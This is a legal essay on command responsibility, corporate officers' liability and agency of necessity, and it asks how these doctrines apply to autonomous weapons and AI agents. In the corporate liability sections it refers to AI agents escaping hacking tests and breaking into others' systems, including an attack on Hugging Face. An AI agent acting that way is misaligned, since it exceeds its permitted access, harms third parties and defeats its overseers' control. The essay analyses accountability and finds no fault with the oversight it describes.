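The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC, is much more precise. To convict a military commander under Article 28(a), whose text appears in the law report *Prosecutor v. Bemba*, a prosecutor must prove four things:

- Effective control over the forces that committed the crimes. The ICTY defines this as the material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct. A formal title is neither necessary nor sufficient.
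- A crime within the court's jurisdiction, such as a war crime, which those forces committed as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly. Lawyers dispute how strong the causal link must be. The ICC's appeal judges heard argument on it in Bemba's case, but the majority acquitted him without settling it.
- Knowledge. The commander must have known that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known".
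- Failure to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" open to the commander, whether by preventing or repressing the crimes or by referring them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

Article 28(b) applies to other superiors, such as politicians and officials, and is more lenient. A civilian superior is liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, according to Public.Law's *Rome Statute*. The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control. The difference makes some sense, because armies give commanders powers of discipline and reporting that few civilian managers have.

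Under the ICTY's definition, a commander has effective control if he can prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes. The "or" matters greatly for a commander who has lost contact. A general whose radio has failed cannot prevent crimes while he is out of contact, but he keeps effective control because he can still court-martial the culprits when they return. He loses it if the unit mutinies or deserts for good. Influence over people who are not subordinates does not amount to effective control. In the same judgment, the judges rejected the prosecution's argument that "substantial influence" over a prison camp's staff could make a man responsible for their crimes.

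### Čelebići: no general duty to go looking

That camp was Čelebići, in Bosnia, where guards killed and tortured prisoners in 1992. Its commander, Zdravko Mucić, had no letter of appointment and was often away. His own lawyers argued in his defence that discipline was far better when he was there, and that offenders tried to hide their offences from him. Guards have little reason to hide their conduct from a man with no power over them, so this argument helped to convict him by showing that he kept control despite his absences.

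In its 2001 appeal judgment, the ICTY dealt with the question Yamashita's judges had left open. Its statute covered a superior who "knew or had reason to know" of crimes. The prosecution argued that this included a commander who lacked information only because he had seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. The judges disagreed, for three main reasons.

The statute punishes superiors who knew of crimes and failed to act, and contains no separate offence of failing to find out. The trials after the Second World War did not establish one either. Some of those courts wrote of a "duty to know", but the defendants had already received warnings. Wilhelm List, a German general, had received reports of the crimes, and the industrialist Hermann Röchling had seen prisoners' uniforms when he inspected his own factories. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires that superiors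 "had information" pointing to the crimes, and the states that negotiated it rejected a broader "should have known" test. The judges also feared that the prosecution's reading would come close to strict liability, or to punishing commanders for negligence.

However, they set a low threshold for notice. The information need not identify a particular crime, and the commander need not have read it, as long as it was available to him. Reports that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission, can be enough. A commander who could have found out but deliberately chose not to can also be treated as having known.

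This protects commanders from conviction for every surprise in a war, but it also puts a general who sets up a good reporting system and ignores the reports at greater risk of conviction than one who never asks for any. The judges saw this problem and answered that failing to set up a monitoring system may be a matter for military discipline, though that works only if someone above the general is willing to discipline him.

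The ICC's phrase "should have known" may close the gap. In 2009 the pre-trial judges in Bemba's case read it as imposing an active duty to find out what one's troops are doing, whether or not any warning has arrived. The appeal judges later asked the parties whether the ICC and ICTY tests differ, but the majority's judgment did not decide the point. The three tests treat unread and missing reports as follows:

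| Test | An alarming report lay unread on the superior's desk | No report existed, because the superior never arranged for any |
|---|---|---|
| "Had reason to know" (ICTY) | Sufficient | Insufficient, unless the superior deliberately avoided finding out |
| "Should have known" (ICC, military) | Sufficient | Probably sufficient, on the 2009 reading |
| "Consciously disregarded" (ICC, civilian) | Probably insufficient, unless the superior chose not to read it | Insufficient |

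Some hacking laws depend on what a defendant actually knew. Under the ICTY's test, a company that stores its agents' logs without reading them would instead be judged on the information available to it. That test is harder to apply to thousands of raw transcripts than to a report on a desk, because nobody has yet picked out the alarming lines.

### Bemba: convicted, then acquitted by three judges to two

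Bemba led the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC), a political party with its own army, from the northwest of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 he sent troops across the border to help Ange-Félix Patassé, the president of the Central African Republic, put down a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003 and murdered, raped and looted.

In 2016 three trial judges unanimously convicted Bemba as a military commander and sentenced him to 18 years in prison (International Justice Monitor, 2018). They found that he knew of the crimes, had direct lines of communication to his officers in the field, and held ultimate disciplinary authority over the troops.

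Bemba gave a speech to his troops, met Patassé and a United Nations representative, set up inquiries, had some soldiers court-martialled and wrote letters asking for outside help. The trial judges called these measures "a grossly inadequate response" to what he knew, and found that he took them mainly to protect the MLC's image.

A majority of the appeal judges reversed the conviction on 8 June 2018 in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018). They dropped some of the crimes from the case because the charges had not properly covered them, and acquitted Bemba of the rest on the ground that the trial judges had not reasonably assessed the measures he took.

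The majority began by saying that Article 28 does not impose strict liability or require a commander to take every conceivable measure. He may weigh the advantages and disadvantages of different measures and choose the one that least disrupts his operation, provided he can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. Judges must avoid hindsight and identify what he should have done in the actual circumstances, rather than list things he might have done. Except for the higher standard of proof, this is close to an ordinary negligence inquiry.

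The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced as "a remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. A witness had testified that the MLC's investigators relied on local members for addresses, language and contact with civilians. The majority accepted that these limits did not prevent Bemba from investigating, but thought a court had to consider them before calling his measures inadequate. It added that a remote commander who sets up an inquiry is not part of it and is not responsible for its results.

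The majority found six other errors, most of which had little to do with distance. The trial judges had, for example, given too much weight to Bemba's motives, ignored a letter he said he had sent to the Central African prime minister, and faulted him for not redeploying his troops although nobody had warned him that he would have to answer that allegation. They had also failed to estimate how many crimes his troops committed. The majority pointed out that measures insufficient against 500 crimes might be sufficient against 20.

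In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*, Monageng and Hofmański (2018) agreed with the majority that a commander's duty extends only as far as his material ability, but denied that distance had much reduced Bemba's ability. The trial judges had rejected his argument because two of his own missions had operated in the Central African Republic at the height of the fighting. The mixed inquiry showed how he could overcome the practical difficulties. The dissenters called his argument speculative because he had never explained how distance had hampered any particular measure he took or attempted.

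They also disagreed about weak inquiries. Under the majority's approach, a court may blame a commander for an inquiry's shortcomings only if they were serious, he knew about them, they could be corrected, and he had the authority to correct them. Monageng and Hofmański thought that a commander whose inquiry produces poor results must try the other measures available to him, whoever caused the inquiry to fail.

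Amnesty International's human rights blog soon criticised the acquittal in an article titled *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility*. It argues that a general distinction based on location would let remote commanders shirk their duties, and points out that the trial judges had treated Bemba's location as a key consideration. A companion article, *Making sense of command responsibility*, also finds serious problems in the trial judges' analysis of the measures he took, so the conviction was open to criticism too.

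On the question of distance, the dissent is more convincing than the majority. Bemba had already sent investigators across the border, so he can't easily claim that the border stopped him from investigating. The majority made a fair point about his right to know the case against him, but that point didn't depend on how far he was from his troops. For this reason, and because one of the three judges in the majority endorsed only the "essence" of its reasons, the acquittal is weak authority for any broad defence based on remoteness.

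### What distance excuses, and what it does not

Article 28 suggests that a commander's duties differ before, during and after a loss of contact with his troops. While he has no contact with them, he is not guilty merely because he failed to stop them. He still has to answer for the training, orders and reporting arrangements he gave them before they left, and for whether he investigates and punishes once he learns what they did. The cases support some parts of this more strongly than others.

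The excuse for the period of lost contact has good support in principle. Both sides in Bemba accepted that a commander's duty depends on what he is able to do, and Stone had written much the same in 1946. But neither case excused a commander who was truly cut off. Yamashita was cut off for much of the campaign and was hanged. Bemba went free, but his distance had made only investigation harder. He was in touch with his officers and eventually ordered the withdrawal himself.

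The case of Augustin Ndindiliyimana, who commanded Rwanda's national gendarmerie during the 1994 genocide, comes closer. The trial judges accepted, in a passage that Case Matrix Network reproduces, that he had trouble communicating with some units and could not always learn what his men were doing. They still convicted him in 2011 because they found that he knew or had reason to know of particular crimes. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2014. The trial judges' approach of weighing communication problems separately for each crime is still sensible, because a commander who lost touch with one unit may have been well informed about another.

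Duties before departure have less support in criminal law than one might expect. Bemba's trial judges found that some of his soldiers had received little or no training, that at least one senior officer was unfamiliar with the MLC's code of conduct or untrained in it, and that Bemba had done nothing to correct this. Monageng and Hofmański cited these findings, but the majority acquitted him without discussing them. Article 28 is also hard to apply to poor preparation alone, because it requires that the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that his forces were committing crimes or about to commit them. A general who sends out untrained men with no radio has behaved badly, but he may not have known that they were about to commit crimes.

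Preparation matters more as evidence of what a commander knew. The ICTY judges listed the training and character of troops among the facts that can put a commander on notice, so a general who knows that his men are untrained and violent will find it harder to claim that their crimes surprised him. Commanders have firmer duties outside criminal law. *Duty of commanders*, in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, explains that the law of war also places obligations on commanders that they can breach without committing a war crime. The usual sanction for poor preparation is therefore disciplinary, and it depends on superiors being willing to impose it.

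The duty to act after troops commit crimes has the clearest support. Both Article 28 and the ICTY's definition of control include it, and a commander who lost contact with his troops must still act once contact returns. Bemba's acquittal narrows this duty but does not remove it. A commander who opens an honest inquiry has some protection if others carry it out badly, but not if he knows that it is seriously defective and has the power to fix it. The dissent would require more persistence, which seems right when the troops are still in the field, since a weak inquiry won't protect the next victim.

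Punishing past crimes and preventing new ones also overlap. Suppose a commander loses contact with a patrol for three days and learns on its return that it looted a village. He may be blameless for the looting. If he sends the same patrol back the next week with the same orders and no officer to watch it, he can no longer plead ignorance, and he has chosen to risk losing contact again. OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking test on 7 July resembles the commander's decision to send the patrol back, if the law can treat a machine as a subordinate.

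## Applying command responsibility to machines and to company officers

The longest-running legal and philosophical debate about machines as subordinates concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human approving each strike. Suppose an army launches a small attack drone to search a valley for armoured vehicles. The enemy jams its radio link, and the drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier and destroys it. If a soldier had deliberately fired on the bus, a court could try the soldier and perhaps the commander. But no soldier chose the bus, and the commander intended to attack only armoured vehicles.

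### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator can do this once a machine learns from its own experience, so blaming either would be unfair.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the argument to military weapons that pick their own targets. He thought it unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, or the commander, who doesn't control which targets it picks. He also thought it pointless to blame the machine, because it can't suffer punishment. Sparrow believed a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

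Both philosophers overstate the importance of unpredictability. Someone who releases a tiger in a shopping street can't predict whom it will bite, but is plainly responsible for the bite. Responsibility depends on whether the person could foresee that kind of harm and had a choice about risking it. The gap exists only for harms that nobody could reasonably have expected.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and a crime requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. A drone has no guilty mind, so it commits no crime that its commander could be held responsible for failing to prevent or punish. This objection is probably decisive under the current wording of the Rome Statute, although governments could amend it.

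Human Rights Watch also makes three weaker points: commanders will often not know what a weapon is about to do, they may be unable to stop it if communications fail or it acts too fast, and nobody can punish a robot. The organisation asks, for instance, whether one robot's unlawful attack would put a commander on notice about others of the same model. It should, at least if they run the same software, because copies of a program, unlike soldiers in a platoon, are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions. And though an army can't punish a drone, it can ground the whole fleet until someone fixes the fault, which would do more to prevent another such attack than a court martial.

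### Three ways to close the gap

The simplest reply is to treat the drone as a weapon, like an artillery shell, and the commander as the person who used it. Whether the drone had a guilty mind is then irrelevant. Human Rights Watch argues that this changes little, because a commander who didn't expect civilian deaths has not intentionally attacked civilians.

That answer stops working once a commander has seen the same mistake happen repeatedly. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the ICTY held that attacking civilians recklessly counts as attacking them wilfully. A commander who has watched his drones destroy buses and keeps launching them over busy roads could be reckless in this sense. Such a case would be less likely to succeed at the ICC, because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and many lawyers think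 this excludes recklessness.

Criminal law also deals badly with small risks that commanders take many times. If the drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in 2% of launches, a commander who orders 500 launches should expect about ten destroyed buses. But a court trying the commander for destroying one bus would focus on what he knew about that launch, which had a 98% chance of avoiding the mistake.

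The law professor Peter Margulies proposes adapting command responsibility to computer-guided force. Under his standard of "dynamic diligence", people trained in a weapon's weaknesses would keep adjusting how humans work with it, review its record regularly, and tighten the limits on where and for how long it may operate. These are sensible duties for a commander. But a court could convict someone for neglecting them only if a law made that neglect a crime, because the weapon itself commits no crime.

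In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof, another law professor, argues that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes that states should pay for these serious violations of the law of war as civil wrongs. This handles the repeated small risk much better than a criminal trial. A state that owed $1 million for each wrongly destroyed bus would expect to pay $10 million for the 500 launches, and could compare that with the cost of better sensors.

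Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it condemns nobody. The objection is fair about punishment, but the organisation concludes too quickly that such payments would not deter. Collecting the money is the larger difficulty. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. The families on the bus would probably need their own government to bring a claim, or a new body to hear one.

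### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) worked from a shared draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). The December 2025 version says that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It would also require states to place the weapons under a responsible chain of human command and have ways to investigate incidents.

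The same draft recommends that states limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks that a weapon out of reach can undertake alone. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure either that someone can deactivate it in time or that it disables itself. International criminal law barely enforces such duties of preparation against commanders, so putting them in a treaty would fill a gap.

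The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Their Dutch chairman told a preparatory meeting that the report still covered human judgement and control, responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria's delegate complained of important deletions and of last-minute changes by a few delegations. Xinhua's 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported that The Washington Post had identified the United States and Russia as responsible. The deleted clauses would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and would have required humans to review AI-chosen targets before a strike.

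The clause on reviewing targets matters for liability as well as for safety. A human who approves a target knows what the weapon is about to attack, so a court can judge that decision directly. Without the review, there may be nobody who knew. In its March statement to the experts, the treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) said more generally that meaningful accountability is possible only if humans have meaningful control.

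The treaty's members met again in November but did not agree to negotiate binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that states instead promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal force. Løvold favours a treaty, but *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Governments accept that humans must answer for these weapons but have no new binding rule on what those humans must do before launching one.

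### Park and the rats in the warehouse

Companies can blame their machines too. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. His position does not settle which person inside the company should be held responsible. American law addresses this with the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which does not require a guilty subordinate.

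The doctrine began with the prosecution of Joseph Dotterweich, president and general manager of a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded, and shipping them was a federal crime even if nobody knew. The jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four. The majority reasoned that consumers cannot protect themselves, so Congress could place the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". Justice Murphy dissented, joined by Justice Rutledge among others, because nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew of the shipments. Murphy and Rutledge made similar objections in Yamashita's case three years later.

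*United States v. Park* (1975) tested the doctrine on a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about unsanitary conditions at Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rats in the Baltimore warehouse, and the FDA wrote to him again in January 1972. Park consulted his vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. When inspectors returned in March, they found that conditions had improved but that rodents had still contaminated some food.

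Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and argued that he had delegated sanitation to dependable people and could have done nothing more useful than what they were already doing. Under questioning, he admitted that mostly the same people were responsible for both warehouses, and that the Baltimore problem showed the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

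The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to three. Prosecutors must show that an officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. His title alone is not enough, but they don't have to show that he took part in the violation or knew of it. Officers must look for violations and set up measures to prevent them, an active duty that the ICTY refused to impose on military commanders.

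Under *Park*, an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation also has a defence, since the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". The officer must first produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence rarely succeeds. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), birds had got at rice in a Hawaiian warehouse, and the defendants argued that they were already arranging to put up a large wire cage. An appeal court rejected the defence because there was no evidence that they could not have installed the cage earlier.

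The doctrine avoids the objection that defeats command responsibility for drones. The offence was shipping or storing food in an illegal condition, and the officer was held responsible for allowing it, even though neither the rats nor the birds had committed a crime. A legislature could similarly define an offence for AI agents by what the agent did, regardless of what it or anyone else intended.

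Such offences are usually minor, but they can lead to prison. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, Austin DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran the Iowa egg producer Quality Egg, pleaded guilty as responsible officers but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeal court upheld the sentences in 2016.

### Caremark: a duty owed to the company

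Company law imposes a separate duty of oversight on directors. Its source is *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a healthcare company that had paid around $250 million over allegations that it illegally paid doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge approved a modest settlement and explained that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. Later Delaware decisions hold directors liable if they set up no such system at all, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. In 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty to officers.

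Most of these claims fail because carelessness is not enough to make directors liable. One that survived a motion to dismiss, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), involved the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholders alleged that Blue Bell's board had no committee, schedule or procedure for hearing about food safety.

The larger limitation is that directors owe this duty to the company. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors over the two 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families, who had to bring their own claims. Many AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. That requirement doesn't help victims sue either, because under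 Delaware law it creates no duty to members of the public.

### The chief executive whose agents act unattended

Neither doctrine would easily make a chief executive liable today if the company's agents broke into someone else's computers. Park doesn't cover offences that require knowledge, as those in the main hacking statutes do. A Caremark claim requires shareholders willing to sue and a board that ignored the risk almost completely or chose to disregard warnings. OpenAI's responders investigated their alarms in June and July 2026, so a claim that the company had no reporting system would probably fail. Shareholders would have a better claim if they could show that directors received those warnings and ignored them.

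Suppose, however, that a legislature made it an offence for a company's agent to break into another organisation's systems, regardless of what anyone at the company knew. Under Park's test, the chief executive would be an obvious defendant, because he or she would have had the authority to stop a test, pay for monitoring and hire people to read the alerts at night. Prosecutors would cite the escapes of May and June as earlier warnings, as they did the letter about the Philadelphia warehouse in Park.

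The defence of powerlessness would then need careful drafting. A chief executive who is asleep when the agent escapes can't stop it, but Hata shows that a court would look at the months beforehand. The executive might say, correctly, that nobody knows how to train an agent that never disobeys. Prosecutors would reply that the company could have kept the agent off the internet or not run it at all. If that reply always succeeds, executives are held responsible for every escape. A better test would be whether the company had taken the precautions available for that kind of agent and task.

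### For and against making executives personally liable

The best reason to punish executives is that fines on a large company can become a cost of doing business. If a year of continuous monitoring costs $10 million and the largest likely penalty is $3.5 million, a company that cares only about money will pay the penalty. A chief executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, and also controls the monitoring budget.

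However, personal liability can miss that person. A company might appoint a head of agent safety who has no power to delay a release, then offer them to prosecutors when something goes wrong. Park's insistence on real authority gives some protection against this. But an on-call engineer who advised against a test and could have halted it also had authority to correct the problem. A careless prosecutor might charge the engineer rather than the executive who decided how many people would be on call.

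An offence that requires knowledge is difficult to prove, because many employees may each know a small part of what happened. Removing that requirement, as Park does, makes proof easier but also means convicting some people who did nothing most of us would call wrong. That may be acceptable for a company testing hundreds of hacking agents, but it would be harsh for the owner of the bakery chain, who could get a criminal record because an ordering agent found an old password.

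Executives may also become too cautious, because they would bear the whole punishment for an accident while most of the benefit from useful agents would go to customers and shareholders. They might cut safety testing among the first things, since a test that removes an agent's safeguards is risky by design and brings in no direct revenue. An exemption for tests in properly sealed environments would reduce this problem.

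Executives might also prefer not to hear about problems. Ignorance is no defence under the Park doctrine, but prosecutors prefer to charge people who have received warnings, as Park himself had, so a nervous executive may still discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. One remedy is to punish concealment directly. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has a similar rule. If a company fails to give the regulator information it has demanded, the senior manager named as responsible for the response can be prosecuted.

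According to Sina's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that insurers increasingly fear that the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, may be held responsible for their models' behaviour. After incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, insurers and their lawyers were studying whether insurers would have to pay under directors' and officers' policies, which cover managers against claims over how they run a company. This is evidence that insurers expect lawsuits, but it doesn't show that any court has held an executive liable.

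Insurance would weaken the deterrent in civil cases, as it did for Boeing's directors, but it can't cover a prison sentence. Insurers can restore some of the civil deterrent by charging careless companies more. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its directors' and officers' cover is becoming more expensive.

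On balance, a narrow offence is easier to justify than general liability for whatever an agent does. It could apply to an executive who runs dangerous agents with nobody able to stop them, restarts them after an escape without finding out the cause, or hides an escape from its victims. A human makes each of these decisions while still in control, so a court would not have to treat the agent as a soldier. A conviction would not by itself compensate Hugging Face or the café, and few executives could personally cover a very large loss, so victims would still need a claim against the company.

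## The Gratitudine and the sold tomatoes: what a master may do when the owner cannot be asked

For most of history a shipowner had no way to send orders to a ship at sea. A voyage could last for months, and a letter travelled no faster than another ship could carry it. Courts accepted that the master (the legal term for a ship's captain) would be out of reach, and did not blame owners for it. They worked out what he could do in other people's names without asking them.

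Those rules determine whether a principal, the person on whose behalf someone else acts, must honour a contract the master made and repay what he spent. They do not cover compensation for injured strangers, so they would not by themselves get the café its $9,000 back.

### The Roman action against the ship's operator

A Roman merchant who sold rope to a ship's master in a distant port seldom knew much about the master. Many masters were slaves, whom a creditor could not sue. Roman magistrates therefore let the merchant sue the ship's operator, the person who took its earnings, on contracts that the master had made for the ship. The *Digest*, a collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, sets out this right to sue in book 14, title 1. The jurist Ulpian explains there that a customer can usually ask about a shop manager before doing business, but someone dealing with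 a ship's master may have no chance to.

The operator was liable only for contracts within the job he had given the master. If he had appointed the master to carry beans or hemp and the master took on marble, the operator was not liable. A lender who financed repairs had to show that the ship needed them when he lent the money, but he did not have to show that the master had spent the money on repairs. This divided the risk sensibly, because the lender could inspect the ship, while the operator had chosen the master and could have judged his honesty.

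Ulpian held the operator liable for a deputy whom the master had appointed against the operator's orders, because people who dealt with ships needed that protection. An AI agent raises a similar problem when it passes part of its task to a second agent unknown to the deployer.

### The Gratitudine: pledging other people's cargo

*The Gratitudine* (1801) concerned whether a ship's master could bind people who had not appointed him. His ship, on its way from Trieste to London, put into Lisbon badly damaged. To pay for repairs, he took out a bottomry bond, a loan that falls due only if the ship arrives safely. As security he pledged the ship, the freight (the fee for carrying the cargo), and the cargo itself, which belonged to merchants who knew nothing about the loan.

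Sir William Scott, later Lord Stowell, upheld the pledge in the English Admiralty court. Chancellor James Kent relied on his reasoning and summarised it closely in the New York Court of Chancery's *Searle v Scovell* (1819). Scott accepted that a master ordinarily has nothing to do with the cargo beyond keeping it safe and delivering it. But the law already let a master throw cargo overboard to save the ship, or use it to pay a ransom, and Scott reasoned that he could abuse those powers as easily as a power to borrow. Scott also thought the law could not have intended valuable goods to perish in a foreign port because there was no one to care for them. He concluded that in a sudden and unforeseen emergency, the master's role as agent is "forced upon him by the general policy of the law".

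Suppose a merchant has £8,000 of goods stuck in Lisbon, and repairs to the ship will cost £1,500. If no other ship is available, the merchant is better off with a debt than with goods that never arrive. For that reason, a master may pledge the whole cargo or sell part of it to finish the voyage, but he may not sell all of it, because then there would be nothing left to deliver.

Scott's comparison with throwing cargo overboard is less convincing. A master in a storm has minutes to decide, but repairs take weeks, during which he could write to the cargo's owners. Later judges dealt with this by requiring him to try to contact them.

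Kent's own case concerned the *Middlesex*, which put into Fayal in the Azores on its way to New York and was beyond repair. The master hired a second ship to carry the surviving cargo, but the cargo's owner offered to pay only the original freight. Kent held that the owner had to pay the higher cost. He drew on the French jurist Émerigon, who thought it better to require the master to hire another ship at the owner's expense than to give him the option of hiring one at his own. A master who had to pay for the second ship himself might well leave the goods behind.

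### The four conditions

English judges developed these ideas into agency of necessity, the power to bind a principal in an emergency when the agent cannot consult the principal. It has four conditions.

- There must be an emergency, meaning that the principal will suffer a serious loss unless someone acts before instructions can arrive. In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), London fur dealers sold skins that they were holding for a Romanian customer whom the First World War had cut off. The judge found no necessity, because the dealers could have put the furs in cold storage.
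- It must be impracticable to get the principal's instructions in time.
- The agent must act in good faith in the principal's interest. The fur dealers failed this condition as well. Prices had risen since the customer bought the skins, and the judge found that the dealers had not acted honestly for his benefit.
- The act must be reasonable. In *Australasian Steam Navigation Co v Morse* (1872), Sir Montague Smith asked what would appear best "to the judgment of a wise and prudent man". Judges therefore assess the choice on what the master could see at the time, not on how it turned out.

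American courts also expected a master to try less drastic measures before selling or pledging the cargo. In *Ross v The Active* (1808), the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Pennsylvania allowed this only if he could not raise the money in other ways.

In *The Julia Blake* (1883), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a master's pledge of cargo was invalid. His ship, sailing from Rio de Janeiro to New York, had put into St Thomas in distress, and he pledged the cargo to pay for repairs. The lender could not enforce the pledge against the cargo because the cargo's owner could have reclaimed the goods and sent them on by another ship for much less. The court required lenders to inquire, at their own risk, whether the absent owner would or should have agreed. This gives an absent principal some protection that does not depend on the master's judgment, because a careful lender will refuse a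 bad deal.

### Tomatoes at Weymouth

In *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (1920, usually cited by its 1921 report), the Court of Appeal held a railway company liable for selling a customer's tomatoes because it could have asked him first. The company had agreed to carry the tomatoes from Jersey to London by way of Weymouth. Bad weather delayed the ship, and then a strike by railwaymen held up the unloading. When the company found that some of the tomatoes were going bad, it sold the consignment locally without contacting the owner, though it could have done so when the ship came in. Selling might have been sensible, but the choice was the owner's, and he might have preferred to send a lorry.

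Morse had already set out how hard a master must try to reach the owner. The case arose from the sale of sea-damaged wool. The Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for Britain's colonies, said this depended on the urgency, the distance and the means of communication. A master had to ask the owner only if he could reasonably expect a reply before he had to act.

A message can be sufficient notice to a cargo's owner even if he does not reply. In *Fewster Wilkinson and Others v Thomas Wilson and Others* (1853), better known as *The Bonaparte*, a British consul wrote on a master's behalf to the firms in Hull that were due to receive the cargo. He described the damage to the ship but did not mention repairs or ask for money. Nobody answered, and the Privy Council held that the letter was sufficient notice before the master pledged the cargo. American judges later wanted the message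 to say that the master needed to pledge the cargo. Their rule is better, because an owner told only that a ship is damaged does not know that he has a decision to make.

The conditions have changed little since then, but the telegraph, radio and satellite telephone have made them much harder to meet. A master who can ring the owner from the bridge can rarely say that it was impracticable to ask, so the power still exists but applies less often.

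### The Winson: an owner who could be reached but did not answer

In January 1975 the bulk carrier *Winson* ran aground on a reef in the South China Sea with a cargo of American wheat for the Food Corporation of India. Professional salvors took 15,429 tonnes of the wheat to Manila and paid to store it under cover, because it would have spoiled in the open. The corporation knew where its wheat was but gave no instructions. It later refused to pay $110,982 of the storage costs (*China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)*, House of Lords, 1981).

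The salvors could not easily rely on agency of necessity, because the corporation had been in contact throughout. The judges awarded them the money under the law of bailment, under which a person holding someone else's goods must take reasonable care of them and may charge the owner the reasonable cost of doing so. The judges confined the strict communication condition to cases where the agent makes a contract with an outsider in the owner's name. For reimbursement, it was enough that the owner had failed to give instructions.

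Lord Sumption traced the same principle through two older cases in the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012). In one, a ship took petroleum to Le Havre near the end of the Franco-Prussian war, but the port was full of munitions and closed to flammable cargo, so the ship carried the petroleum back to London. The ship's owners recovered freight for the return voyage. In the other, nobody collected a horse from the railway station at Sandy, in Bedfordshire. There was no emergency, but somebody had to feed the horse. The railway company paid for a stable for four months, then delivered the horse to its owner's farm and successfully sued him for the bill.

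Reimbursement also has limits. In *Burns Philp v Gillespie* (1947), the High Court of Australia considered a ship bound for Singapore when the Japanese captured the city in February 1942. The master abandoned the voyage without consulting the cargo's owners, and the ship brought the cargo home. According to a summary in the CMI Database, a collection of shipping judgments, the majority refused to award freight for the return journey. Justice Dixon asked whether the shipowner could charge for that journey without suffering any specific detriment in looking after the goods.

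### What treaties still leave to the master

In *The Choko Star* (1990), the English Court of Appeal held that a master had no general authority to sign a salvage contract for the cargo's owners, and had to meet the conditions of necessity. Article 6 of the 1989 Salvage Convention gives him authority to sign for the owners of both the ship and the cargo, whether or not he could reach them first. The reason is that a large ship may carry goods for hundreds of owners, and a master whose ship is sinking can't contact them all. To prevent abuse, Article 7 lets a court change or annul a contract if someone agreed to unfair terms under the influence of danger.

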